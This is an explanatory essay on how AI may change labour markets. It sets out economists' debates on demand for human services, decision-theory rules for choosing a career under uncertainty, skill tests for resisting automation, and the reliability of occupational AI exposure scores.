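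How long such a law lasts depends partly on why people support it. A rule that exists because human doctors make fewer mistakes loses its justification when machines become safer, but a rule that only a human may sentence a criminal could last however much machines improve. Some rules mainly protect people already in the occupation from competition. One test is whether people who earn nothing from the rule would still want it if machines were safer and cheaper. The Illinois law protects patients from bad advice and also protects therapists from cheap competitors. If trials showed that chatbots helped patients as much as therapists did, the law would mainly protect therapists' incomes.

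Illinois might still keep the law. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks in 1949, citing the risk of fire, and kept the ban for decades after drivers in other states had shown they could do it safely. But competitors are harder to keep out when people can buy the service online. A patient in Illinois can still describe a bad week to a general-purpose chatbot.

### Trammell's doubts

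Phil Trammell accepts that human services could in principle take over the economy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person gets and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, so its price falls. If L stays at 1 while machines produce more and more, spending changes like this:

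| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

The result depends on machines making more of the same products rather than new ones. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend almost everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. AI could invent new products much faster than people have. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of US output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

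Services performed by people also take up customers' time. Someone who goes to a play gives up an evening they could spend on something else, and if AI creates far better entertainment, the theatre might stay empty even if tickets were free. Trammell also doesn't expect rich people's desire for status to preserve human jobs. They may hire servants to impress each other, but they can also compete over who owns the most, and those who prefer to compete that way will end up with more of the wealth.

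Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. Education, care, hospitality and therapy are far larger sectors, and he thinks the human part of these services will matter more once machines do the rest. He also points out that rich people today can buy a huge range of machine-made goods and still spend heavily on personal service. Trammell answers that this range doesn't include goods that haven't been invented yet.

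Both economists cite a study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, but that new technology has more than offset this effect, so labour's share of income has fallen. This favours Trammell, but not decisively, because Hubmer's data don't distinguish services that need human workers from services for which customers want them. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink but expects it to remain substantial, while Trammell thinks it will probably approach zero. Trammell thinks wages could rise even if labour's share falls.

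### How many jobs, and at what pay?

Imas counts nearly 50 million US workers, or about three in ten, in the sectors he has in mind. Customers' preferences alone would probably protect far fewer jobs, because nurses also fill in records and waiters also carry plates. If customers insisted on a person for only half of the hours, today's demand would support about 25 million full-time jobs, though richer customers might buy more hours. Imas told Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational, since collecting it would mean asking customers what they would pay for each service with and without a person.

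A strong preference for humans doesn't guarantee good pay either. Parents might be willing to pay $30 an hour extra for a human carer, but if millions of people who have lost office jobs want the work, competition could push the wage far below what those parents would pay. Pay holds up better where a licence limits the number of workers, or where customers want one particular person, as fans want a certain singer. Few workers are sought out individually like this. A patient, for example, may be happy with any kind nurse.

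Customers also need an income. In *Who Pays for What Remains?*, Vishnoi objects that teachers, musicians and carers can't support one another indefinitely if the income from automated production goes to the owners of machines and land. Suppose they spend 60 percent of their income on each other's services and the rest on rent, energy and machine-made goods. If an owner pays a musician $100, the musician spends $60 on lessons, the teacher spends $36 on childcare, and so on, until they have earned $250 in total. Their total income is always two and a half times what comes in from outside, so if the owners buy nothing from them and the government pays no benefits, they earn nothing. Patel made a similar point to Imas, that people will buy things from an automated economy, but its machines have no use for a human barista's coffee. A preference for human carers would therefore create many more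 jobs if most families received some of the income from AI than if a few thousand owners kept it all.

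## How can someone choose a career when the future of work is unknown?

A student has to choose a course or a first job years before anyone knows what AI will be able to do, what customers will still want from people, or who will receive the income from the machines. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides several rules for making a reasonable choice. No rule can identify the career that will turn out best, and different rules can lead the same student to different careers.

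### Known odds and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the chances, from uncertainty, where nobody can measure them (Rakow, 2010, *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*). *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that known odds are rare outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins, so almost all real decisions involve uncertainty. Uncertainty varies in degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where we know only that a probability lies within some range, and others where we know nothing about it. An insurer with records of a million drivers can estimate the chance of an accident fairly well, but a student who wonders whether machines will do accountants' work in 2045 has no earlier cases to count.

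RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The future of work is uncertain in at least the first two ways. Restrepo and Barnett use different models of how machines would affect wages, and AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two versions of nearly the same milestone.

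One response to such disagreement is to average the projections. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six projections of occupations' exposure to AI and found marked differences. They then averaged five models, including one of their own, to give students and career counsellors a clearer signal. An average is useful if the models measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, but less useful if they differ on what AI will do. If one model scores an occupation 10 out of 100 and another scores it 90, a student who plans for 50 is preparing for a future that neither model predicts.

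Manski (2026) makes a similar complaint about climate research in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Averaging climate models can seem to improve accuracy for purely algebraic reasons, and a model that fits the past won't necessarily forecast well. Manski would rather treat each credible model as possibly true and look for a choice that does reasonably well under all of them.

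### Three choices and three futures

In a hypothetical example, a student can earn 3 units a year after eight years of training, 1.8 after two years of training, or 1.2 by starting work now. In three scenarios, human work keeps its value for 40, 15 or 7 years from today and then pays nothing. Total earnings ignore tuition and discounting, so a unit earned in thirty years counts as much as one earned now.

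| Choice | 40 years | 15 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training | 96 | 21 | 0 |
| Short training | 68.4 | 23.4 | 9 |
| Starting now | 48 | 18 | 8.4 |

The student can rule out starting now, because short training pays more in all three futures. Manski reports that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every possible future and better in some. But short training leads by only 0.6 units in the 7-year future, so a tuition fee larger than that would bring starting now back into consideration.

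Long training is best if human work keeps its value for 40 years, and short training is best if human work keeps its value for only 15 years or 7. Someone who doesn't know how long it will keep its value needs a further rule to choose between them.

### Highest expected value

An option's expected value is the average of its totals across the possible futures, weighted by each future's probability. If the three futures are equally likely, long training has an expected value of 39 units, short training 33.6 and starting now 24.8. Long training has the highest expected value because of its large advantage in the 40-year future.

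The student doesn't need exact odds to use this rule. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of the 40-year, 15-year and 7-year futures. Long training has a higher expected value than short training if

27.6p > 2.4q + 9r.

Long training is better if p is above 25 percent, and short training is better if p is below 8 percent, however the student divides the remaining probability between the other two futures. The division matters only when p is between those figures. Two people could therefore disagree about whether p is 40 or 70 percent and still agree about what to study.

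The table covers only futures in which all human work loses its value at once. Suppose instead that AI takes over the long-trained profession after 15 years, while other work keeps its value for 40. Someone with long training would earn 21 units in the profession and then 30 from 25 years of untrained work, for a total of 51. Someone with short training would still earn 68.4. If this fourth future is as likely as each of the others, short training has a slightly higher expected value, at 42.3 units compared with 42 for long training.

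### Best worst case and the value of security

A student who can't estimate even rough odds for each future could choose the option with the best worst-case outcome. The worst cases are 0 for long training, 9 for short training and 8.4 for starting now, so this rule favours short training.

This rule leaves out most of the table. It would lead to short training even if long training paid a thousand units a year in the 40-year future and the 7-year future were extremely unlikely. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic", according to Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

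People can value security without going that far. An extra unit usually matters more to someone who has little, and one way to represent this is to replace each total with its square root. Going from 0 to 9 units then counts as much as going from 49 to 100. With equal odds, the average score is 5.4 for short training, 4.8 for long training and 4.7 for starting now. If the two shorter futures are equally likely, long training is best only when the probability of the 40-year future is above 52 percent, compared with 17 percent without the square roots.

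Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that the worst-case rule is the extreme form of this caution. As a person's dislike of bad outcomes grows without limit, their choice comes to depend only on the worst possible future, however unlikely it is.

How cautious a student should be depends on what else they have to live on. If savings, family or benefits would provide another 10 units in every future, long and short training would be almost equally good under the square-root rule with equal odds. Two equally able students with the same beliefs about AI could therefore reasonably choose differently if only one has parents who could support them.

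Attitudes to risk seem to have a large effect on decisions about education. *Stepping stone and option value in a model of postsecondary education* (Trachter, 2015) models American students who left high school in 1972. In the model, if these students had cared only about average results, the share enrolling in four-year colleges would have risen from 27 percent to nearly 50 percent, and the share in academic two-year colleges would have fallen from nearly 16 percent to 10 percent.

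### Smallest maximum regret

Regret is the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. In the 40-year future, short training yields 68.4 units and long training yields 96, so the regret from choosing short training is 27.6 units.

| Choice | 40 years | 15 years | 7 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long training | 0 | 2.4 | 9 | 9 |
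| Short training | 27.6 | 0 | 0 | 27.6 |
| Starting now | 48 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 48 |

The regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is long training. Training for eight years for nothing would leave the student 9 units worse off than the best alternative, while missing a long professional career would leave them 27.6 units worse off. Like the worst-case rule, the regret rule requires no probabilities, but it gives the opposite answer because it is based on how much the student might lose by choosing wrongly, not how little they might end up with.

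That answer depends heavily on which futures are in the table. If the longest lasted 20 years instead of 40, the largest regret from short training would be only 3.6, and short training would be the better choice under this rule. The same is true for any length below 24.5 years. Anderson and Zachary warn that people who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The result also depends on how much the student values security. If square roots are used to reflect a preference for security, the largest regret is 3 for long training and 1.5 for short training, so short training is again the better choice.

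A stranger problem is that adding an option the student would never take can change the recommended choice. Suppose the student could also play professional football for seven years, earning 30 units in total whatever happens to AI, and then never work again. The best possible total in the 7-year future is now 30, so the regret from long training rises to 30. The largest regret from short training is still 27.6, so short training becomes the recommended choice. Football isn't chosen because its largest regret is 66. Manski doesn't consider this problem a good enough reason to reject the rule, because when the rule picks out a single option, no other option is at least as good in every future. But students should leave unrealistic careers out of the table because they can change the result.

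The regret rule can also favour a mixture of choices. Manski shows this for a planner who can give different treatments to different patients. Suppose four siblings agree to pool their earnings. If all of them take long training, their largest regret is 9 units each. If three take long training and one takes short training, it falls to 6.9. One person can't split a career between long and short training in this way, but can build up a range of skills. AEI's *Planning a Career in the Age of AI* (2024) recommends such a "portfolio", so that someone whose best skill loses its value has others to build on.

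### Keeping options open

The calculations so far assume that the student chooses only once, but people drop out, change course and retrain. Option value is the worth of being able to change plans after learning more.

Suppose the first half of a degree costs a student 1 unit, and the second half is equally likely to be worth 4 units or minus 4. The student learns which at the halfway point. A student who had to commit to the whole degree would expect to lose 1 unit, and so would stay at home and get 0. A student who can leave halfway will finish only if the second half is worth 4, and so expects −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 unit. The option to leave is therefore worth 1 unit.

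In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange used the college records of young American men to estimate the value of deciding each year whether to continue, rather than fixing a plan before enrolling. The average high school graduate would have paid $14,900 in 1992 dollars for this option, or 14 percent of the total value of the opportunity to attend college. Students of moderate ability would have paid up to $25,000, because they were the least sure whether college would suit them. The weakest students would have paid almost nothing. About 60 percent of the option's value came from what students learned in their first year.

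Trachter attributes far more of the benefit of college to such options. In that model, the option to drop out accounts for 87 percent of the average return to enrolling in a four-year college. At academic two-year colleges, the option to drop out accounts for 31 percent and the option to transfer to a four-year college for 69 percent, so in the model nobody would enrol there without them. The two studies measure different things, since Stange counts only the gain over the best plan a student could have fixed in advance, which might itself have been to leave after a year. *The Option Value of Human Capital* points out that graduates also have the option of taking jobs that don't require a degree, which limits how badly a degree can turn out.

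These studies are weaker evidence about AI, because the students in them mostly learn about themselves. The students in Stange's study learn from their grades how good they are at academic work, and they also learn about their tastes and the jobs open to them. A student may learn in the first year of a pharmacy degree that they dislike chemistry, but they will learn much less about whether anyone will pay human pharmacists in 2050.

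In the illustrative example, the value of the option to leave depends on what the student learns in time to use it. Suppose the three futures are equally likely, and the student starts long training but can leave after two years.

| What happens after two years | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The student learns nothing about the future and continues | 39 |
| The student learns which future is coming, but leaving brings no qualification | 41 |
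| The student learns which future is coming, and leaving brings the short qualification | 42.8 |

So the option is worth nothing without new information, 2 units with it, and 3.8 units if the first two years also count as a qualification. Between two similar long courses, a student unsure about AI is better off with the one that awards a useful qualification partway through.

New information can also mislead. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) describes how education planners could teach more of a skill because AI makes it easier to teach, without considering that AI may also replace people who have that skill at work. Students could make the same mistake. Someone who learns to program twice as fast with an AI tutor may conclude that programming is a promising career, although the same AI may be lowering what employers will pay for it.

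RAND recommends plans designed from the start to change as people learn more. Before enrolling, a law student could decide to leave with a shorter qualification if local firms are hiring half as many new lawyers by the end of the second year. Setting the condition in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news after spending two years and a lot of money.

However, the longer people keep their options open, the less time they may have to use what they learn. *The Three Axes of Success* (2026) advises people to build skills they can use in many fields early on, and cites a recommendation to explore for the first five to ten years of a career. If human work keeps its value for 40 years, someone who explores for five still has 35 to use what they learned, but if it keeps its value for only seven, they have two. Exploring is therefore most useful when people expect both to learn something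 and to have time to act on it.

### Are the next steps the same either way?

Benjamin Todd argues in an essay for 80,000 Hours that people don't need to decide whether full automation is coming, because their "next steps should be the same either way". Partial automation would come first, and it would raise the value of whatever AI can't yet do. Todd therefore advises people to learn the skills most likely to gain value soon, and to earn as much as they can while those skills remain valuable.

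The logic is sound whenever one action is best both with full automation and without it. Suppose someone earning 1.2 units a year takes three months off to learn to use AI tools at work, and earns 0.1 units a year more afterwards. The course costs 0.3 units in lost pay. They end up about 0.4 units better off if human work keeps its value for seven years, and 3.7 units better off if it does so for 40. Short training also beats starting now in every column of the table, so the choice between them doesn't depend on when full automation arrives.

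The claim fails for long training, which is the best choice in the 40-year future but not in the other two. Todd's own advice in the same essay reflects this, urging caution about starting long training such as a PhD or medicine, partly because AI's effects are hard to predict and could speed up. Someone sure that human work would keep its value for 40 years would have much less reason for such caution. But a student who avoids long training gives up 27.6 units if the 40-year future arrives.

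In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd discusses three scenarios. In the fastest, general-purpose AI arrives by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, potentially for several decades. He says the scenario we are in has "a big effect" on career choice, because people with more time should spend more of it building skills and exploring. He thinks younger people should generally plan for somewhat longer scenarios than the shortest, since they could do much more with ten years' experience than as new graduates. Todd is discussing how to do good, so his advice doesn't transfer directly to someone choosing a career for the pay, but his reasoning still applies because both kinds of career reward skills that take years to build.

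Todd's argument also assumes that partial automation will last long enough, and raise pay enough, for people to benefit. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within five years, wages collapse after about three years. In that scenario, a skill that takes four years to learn would come too late, even if it would be the right one to learn under slower automation.

The best next step is most likely to be the same across different futures of work when it is cheap, recovers its cost within a few years and leaves other choices open. Practising with AI tools, taking a short course or trying a job for a summer usually meets these conditions, but starting eight years of medical training, or deciding against it, does not.

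### Futures in which no career helps

Some people wonder whether to plan a career at all, because they expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. *Personal AI Planning*, a parent's blog post, argues that personal choices matter little in either case, and matter most if AI turns out to be less important, perhaps only as transformative as the internet. The parent is therefore largely preparing their children for a world like the recent past.

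Only the differences between two careers matter when comparing them, so a future in which both lead to the same result doesn't affect the choice, however likely it is. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that human work will lose its value after one year. In that future, long and short training would be worth nothing, and starting now would be worth 1.2 units. The other 10 percent is divided equally between the three original futures. Long training still has the highest expected value, at 3.9 units, compared with 3.6 for starting now and 3.4 for short training.

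The worst-case rule would now favour starting work immediately, because 1.2 units is better than nothing, and would ignore the longer futures. Anderson and Zachary consider this a serious defect, since a tiny advantage in a disaster shouldn't outweigh large gains in other futures. The regret rule largely avoids this problem. Long training leads to a regret of only 1.2 units in the one-year future, so its largest regret across all the futures is still 9. When Anderson and Zachary simulated random choices between three options in two equally likely futures, the regret rule had a slightly lower average cost than the worst-case rule (0.329 compared with 0.343).

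*AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) advises people to keep living fairly normal lives. Someone who abandons a career because they expect the world to end soon gains little if they are right and loses a lot if they are wrong.

But people could also lose their wages without becoming rich or dying. What they had earned beforehand would then matter a lot. If someone with short training has 9 units when human work loses its value and someone with long training has none, those 9 units could pay for food and rent. The comparison should include this future, and how much it should count depends on what other income people would receive.

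Suppose that in both the 7-year and 15-year futures, everyone receives 100 units once human work loses its value. That is slightly more than a full career after long training would have paid. If income is valued by its square root and the two futures are equally likely, short training is the better choice without this payment. With the payment, short training's advantage in the 7-year future shrinks from 3 to 0.4, and long training becomes the better choice. A cautious student who expects generous support after automation therefore has more reason to risk long training than one who expects none.

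## Which skills and occupations are likely to keep their value longest?

Benjamin Todd's 2025 essay for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, offers four tests for choosing a skill to learn. AI should make a skill more valuable if the skill is hard for AI, if people need it to put AI to use, if it produces things people would buy far more of, and if others are slow to learn it. A later version in the organization's career guide recommends skills that are already valuable and pass at least two of the tests.

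### The reason for each test

Cheaper AI doesn't lower pay for work that AI can't do. Todd expects AI to have most trouble with work that leaves few records to learn from, such as physical movement, and with "messy" work, which has no clear instructions and no quick way to judge the result. Developers train models partly by grading their attempts at problems. They can grade a maths answer in a second, but may need years to find out whether a company's strategy was good. A skill can also keep its value if customers insist on a person or the law requires one.

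The second test is whether a skill becomes more productive as AI improves. If one person directs ten AI agents and each agent starts doing twice as much, an hour of that person's attention produces twice as much. Todd contrasts this with a tailor of bespoke suits in Naples, whose work AI can't easily copy. Better AI doesn't help the tailor make more suits, so Todd expects the tailor's pay to rise only about as fast as other people's incomes.

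The third test is how much more people buy when the price falls, as they did with cotton cloth. Todd files one tax return a year and wouldn't file a second if AI halved the cost. But people took many more taxi rides once Uber made them cheaper and easier.

The fourth test is about competition from other workers. When employers want more people with some skill, pay rises by roughly

d / (s + e) percent,

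where d is the percentage increase in the number of workers employers want at the old pay, s is how many percent more people take up the work for each 1 percent rise in pay, and e is how many percent fewer workers employers want for each 1 percent rise. Suppose d is 20 and e is 0.5. If people can learn to wait tables in a few weeks, s might be 3.5, and waiters' pay rises by 5 percent. If few people can become specialist electricians quickly, s might be 0.5, and their pay rises by 20 percent.

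In the long run, the first test matters most. Once AI can do the work for less than a person, employers who want more of that work done can buy more AI, no matter how long a person would need to learn to do it.

### Applying the first test in late 2026

Some of the information about AI in Todd's 2025 essay is out of date. Todd put AI's limit in software at tasks of about an hour, and the limit is now about a working week. Todd did warn that AI was improving quickly even at long and messy work.

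AI still has limits, but they have changed. In 2026, the best models failed at most freelance projects and couldn't design useful tests of AI. People were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes, and humanoid robots remained rare. Todd's general categories (physical work, and work that is hard to grade) have therefore lasted better than the examples, and the first test is worth repeating with the newest models.

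The table applies all four tests to three occupations. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Test | Electrician | Junior financial analyst | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for AI | Strong: physical work in varied places | Weak: mostly defined tasks on a computer | Strong for bedside care, weak for records |
| Needed to deploy AI | Strong in data centres, weak in house repairs | Weak, unless the analyst directs AI | Weak |
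| People would buy far more | Medium: more building and power, but few extra repairs | Uncertain | Strong, unless a fixed budget limits it |
| Slow for others to learn | Medium to strong | Medium | Medium to strong |

An electrician's rating depends on the kind of work. According to 80,000 Hours, electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37 percent more than the national average. That fits the theory, though living costs and other local differences could explain part of the gap. If the building boom ended, these electricians would lose their advantage on the second test but could still wire houses. Todd doesn't recommend retraining as a plumber, because plumbers' pay starts from a lower base and plumbing looks weak on the other three tests.

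Junior financial analysts have the worst prospects. Anthropic's March 2026 study of how people use its Claude models found that financial analysts were among the workers most exposed to AI. Todd expects finance to need fewer junior analysts, but thinks people who deal with clients and set the direction of the work could gain. An analyst could aim for one of those senior jobs, but only if firms still hire enough juniors for people to learn the business.

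The evidence for nurses is fairly encouraging. Steele and Cruz found that healthcare practice, which includes nurses, doctors and pharmacists, had more jobs with above-median pay and low AI exposure than any other field. Finance jobs mostly had high pay and high exposure, while nursing aides had low exposure but below-median pay. People also spend a larger share of their income on healthcare as they get richer. However, Todd points out that the government effectively sets the number of nursing jobs in Britain's National Health Service, so demand from patients may not raise pay.

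Employment figures partly support these ratings. Dominski and colleagues found that, over the three years to mid-2026, the number of US workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of growth in its AI exposure. Most of the decline came from office and customer service jobs, while the number of young healthcare workers held up. The decline was also concentrated among young people without degrees, so it is better evidence about clerks than about graduate analysts.

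### What other advisers recommend

Erik Brynjolfsson told young workers at Stanford's 2026 economic summit to use AI to learn and not only to automate, according to SIEPR's *AI's on the job* (2026). He cited research in which employment was falling among workers who used AI to automate tasks and growing among those who used it to learn new skills. But his own payroll study compares occupations, so it can't show that a call-centre worker who starts using AI to learn will be safer than a colleague in the same job.

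Chad Jones advised people to look for the "weak links" in a job, the steps that nobody can automate and that delay the rest. Suppose AI builds an analyst's financial model in a minute, but the analyst needs two days to get reliable figures out of three departments. Getting the figures is the weak link, and an analyst who is good at it is worth more than one who builds elegant models. The advice follows the same reasoning as the O-ring theory. It is a good guide to which skills are valuable today, but the weak link will move as AI improves.

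Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that people should never underestimate how valuable it is to get things done for the boss. She offered no data, but this seems like good advice for any future in which people still work for pay.

In Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano tells young people to "take the messy job". He contrasts filling in clients' tax forms, a single defined task, with the work of a factory's head of engineering, who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, negotiates with workers and managers, and carries out the plan. AI might do many of these tasks well, but Garicano argues that it lacks the local knowledge that connects them and can't walk the factory floor and persuade a manager to change how things work. By the same reasoning, a consultant who only makes slides is in more danger than one who spends half the week with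 clients, and contract lawyers are in more danger than trial lawyers.

Garicano's evidence is mostly examples, such as the small study of how radiologists spend their time. Another example is a programmer who built a software company with $15,000, no employees and a lot of help from Claude, then sold it for $80 million within about six months. We don't know how many people tried something similar and failed. Todd's point about grading gives a better reason to expect messy work to last, because it explains why developers find it hard to train AI to do such work.

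The most common advice is to "learn AI." *Not Everyone Who Learns AI Will Be Saved*, by Hammouda and Imran, traces the slogan that workers will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself, back to Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist. In 2017 he made the claim only about radiologists. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, later made it famous as a claim about everyone.

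Hammouda and Imran argue that learning AI helps some workers much more than others. They borrow the idea of an "expertise threshold" from the economist Simon Johnson, who thinks AI makes people above it more productive and replaces people below it. Workers' options also depend on where they live. A radiologist in Boston who loses work to AI has other well-paid jobs nearby. The roughly 1.3 million people in the Philippines who work in outsourced business services, many of them in customer service, have far fewer alternatives. Hammouda and Imran also cite a survey in which 42 percent of people who used AI at work expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. People who use AI probably tend to have jobs that are more exposed to it, so this doesn't show that learning AI is useless.

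There is a reasonable case for building expertise despite AI. Conversable Economist summarises an argument by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson that a tool must be almost flawless to replace a worker, but not to help one. A laser level can't build a house, for example, but it helps a builder frame one more accurately. As long as AI makes mistakes that experts can catch, experts who use it should do better than either alone, though this argument weakens as the mistakes become rarer.

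Todd, Jones and Garicano would all worry about someone whose whole job is one well-defined task on a computer. Todd, Brynjolfsson and Garicano all want people to become good at using AI. They agree less about manual trades. Garicano expects these to remain untouched for a long time, while Todd considers them safe but not especially lucrative. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if they had reached it independently, because they rely on much the same economic theory and the same few years of employment data.

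### Do exposure scores agree?

Students who want something more precise than "take the messy job" can look up an occupation's AI exposure score, but the score may depend on which index they use. In the indices that Steele and Cruz compared, the highest-scoring occupations included telemarketers in one, genetic counsellors in another, and wastewater treatment operators in a third, which matched job descriptions with AI patents.

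Some pairs of indices agree much better. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between two leading indices, one based on judgements about what language models can do and the other on human ratings of how relevant AI is to different abilities. But Rai (2026) found almost no correlation between either of these and the patent index (−0.03 and 0.03).

Even the agreement between exposure scores may not help much with choosing between office jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through trial and error. Its scores correlate at about 0.92 with the widely used 2023 scores based on GPT-4, but only at about 0.4 when physical tasks are left out of both. So the two sets of scores agree mainly that desk work is more exposed than physical work, and they agree much less about which desk jobs are most exposed.

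Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the scoring. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same tasks and instructions. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of a job's tasks. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. Yin said she would not change her job or her child's major because of one measure. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, found that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine thinking with physical work. Nursing combines the two, so its low score deserves less trust than a roofer's.

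Some of the disagreement is about values and can't be settled with better data. Many indices of AI exposure give a task full credit if a general AI model could at least halve the time it takes, and half credit if that would require additional software. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) varied the partial credit from zero to one. This choice can change which jobs rank as more exposed. For example, job A might have 40 percent of its work earning full credit and 10 percent earning partial credit, while job B has 20 and 60 percent. Job A scores higher if partial credit is set at zero (40 to 20), but job B scores higher if it is set at half (50 to 45).

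| Credit for work that needs additional software | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Half | 45% | 50% |
| Full | 50% | 80% |

Job A is more exposed than job B if only today's general models count, but less exposed if software built on them counts even for half. A student about to start a five-year course should probably give that software more weight than someone looking for work this month, because companies have time to build it before the student starts work. Mouchel and colleagues also found that researchers were still using the 2023 scores in 2026.

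### Have they predicted employment?

Predictions of which jobs will be automated have a mostly poor record. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave insurance underwriters one of the highest risks of automation and recreational therapists one of the lowest. By the end of 2021 the number of underwriters had grown by 16.4 percent and the number of recreational therapists had fallen by 8.9 percent, according to ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022). Across all occupations, higher risk went with worse job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the risk scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in job growth.

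Other methods haven't done much better. Anthropic notes that a well-known study judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, yet a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy growth. The US government's forecasts for each occupation usually got the direction right, but they added little to what could be predicted by extending past trends.

Combining indices of AI exposure may predict unemployment risk better than using one alone. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared exposure scores with US unemployment records from 2010 to 2020. They found that a combination of indices predicted unemployment, although no single index did. Lund and colleagues report that the combination explained about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. However, the records end before ChatGPT's release, and explaining past unemployment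 is easier than forecasting it.

Exposure scores are more reliable for large groups of workers than for one occupation. EIG (2025), a US think tank, repeated its study of AI and employment with five exposure measures and got similar results each time. But Yin and colleagues found that an estimated effect on county employment changed from negative to positive when the scores came from a different model. Dominski and colleagues averaged scores from three companies' models, and their measure identified where the number of young workers fell but didn't predict total employment. A high score is therefore more a reason to ask whether firms still hire beginners in an occupation than to expect the occupation to shrink.

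### "Learn to code"

Around 2015, 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code. The number of software developers in the United States rose from 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024, and the advice worked out well for people who took it. 80,000 Hours now calls the question of whether to learn to code "much more ambiguous". Developer employment stopped growing in 2024, and coding became what AI did best.

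It isn't clear that learning to code has become bad advice. Payroll records show a sharp fall in the number of the youngest developers, but in the national survey that Dominski and colleagues used, technical occupations contributed little to the decline among young workers. Todd thinks spending a month or two learning to code may have become more worthwhile, because AI lets a beginner do much more, but spending years on it may have become less worthwhile.

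The advice lasted about a decade. That was long enough for a 25-year-old who took a short course in 2015 and was earning a developer's salary a year later, but less useful for a ten-year-old who heard it then and will graduate in computer science in 2027. A career can last almost fifty years, so even a very good tip may cover only a fifth of one. 80,000 Hours also remembers this tip because it worked. To know how often such advice is right, we would need a list of everything career advisers recommended in 2015, including the failures.

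### General abilities or a specialism?

If nobody can predict which occupations will last, it seems sensible to develop skills that are useful in all of them, such as learning fast, working with people and directing AI. A manager whose industry disappears can manage in another one, whereas an expert on early Roman portraits, in Todd's example, has fewer other jobs to move to.

The best evidence about general abilities comes from the economist David Deming, whose work Todd cites. Jobs that require social skills have grown faster than average for decades in the United States. Outside computing, jobs that require mathematics have become a smaller share of employment, and their wages have grown more slowly than average. But these trends began long before AI could hold a conversation, and they may not continue.

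"Working with people" also covers several skills that AI affects differently. Steele and Cruz found that people often used Claude for teaching and advising, but rarely used Claude or ChatGPT for directing others, negotiating, caring for people or building teams. Someone good at explaining things may therefore face more competition from AI than someone good at getting a divided team to cooperate. However, low use doesn't prove that AI can't help with such work, because people may not have tried it.

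Learning fast has a drawback under Todd's fourth test. AI tutors make it easier for everybody to learn, so a fast learner can enter a new field sooner but will compete with more newcomers there. Directing AI has a similar problem, since most people can pick up the basics in weeks. Learning a subject well enough to notice when the AI is wrong takes longer.

Garicano's main argument for deep knowledge is that as models improve, fewer people will know enough to add anything. An AI might report a 94 percent chance that a scan shows a tumour, but someone still has to weigh surgery against radiation or waiting, and a person with only a general education can't do that. Employment data offer some support. Dominski and colleagues found that graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the occupations where young workers lost ground. But these graduates also had experience, so the result doesn't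 show that specialists did better than generalists. Graduates' unemployment also rose by about half a percentage point.

Experiments provide some evidence against relying on expertise. Steele and Cruz describe a study of about 5,000 call-centre workers in which AI suggestions helped workers solve 14 percent more problems per hour, and the less skilled gained most. If AI gives beginners much of what experienced colleagues know, experience is worth less. This probably applies more to short, repetitive conversations than to planning cancer treatment. Still, Todd warns that the standard for real expertise will keep rising, and recommends aiming for it only if you can reach the front of a field quickly and stay there.

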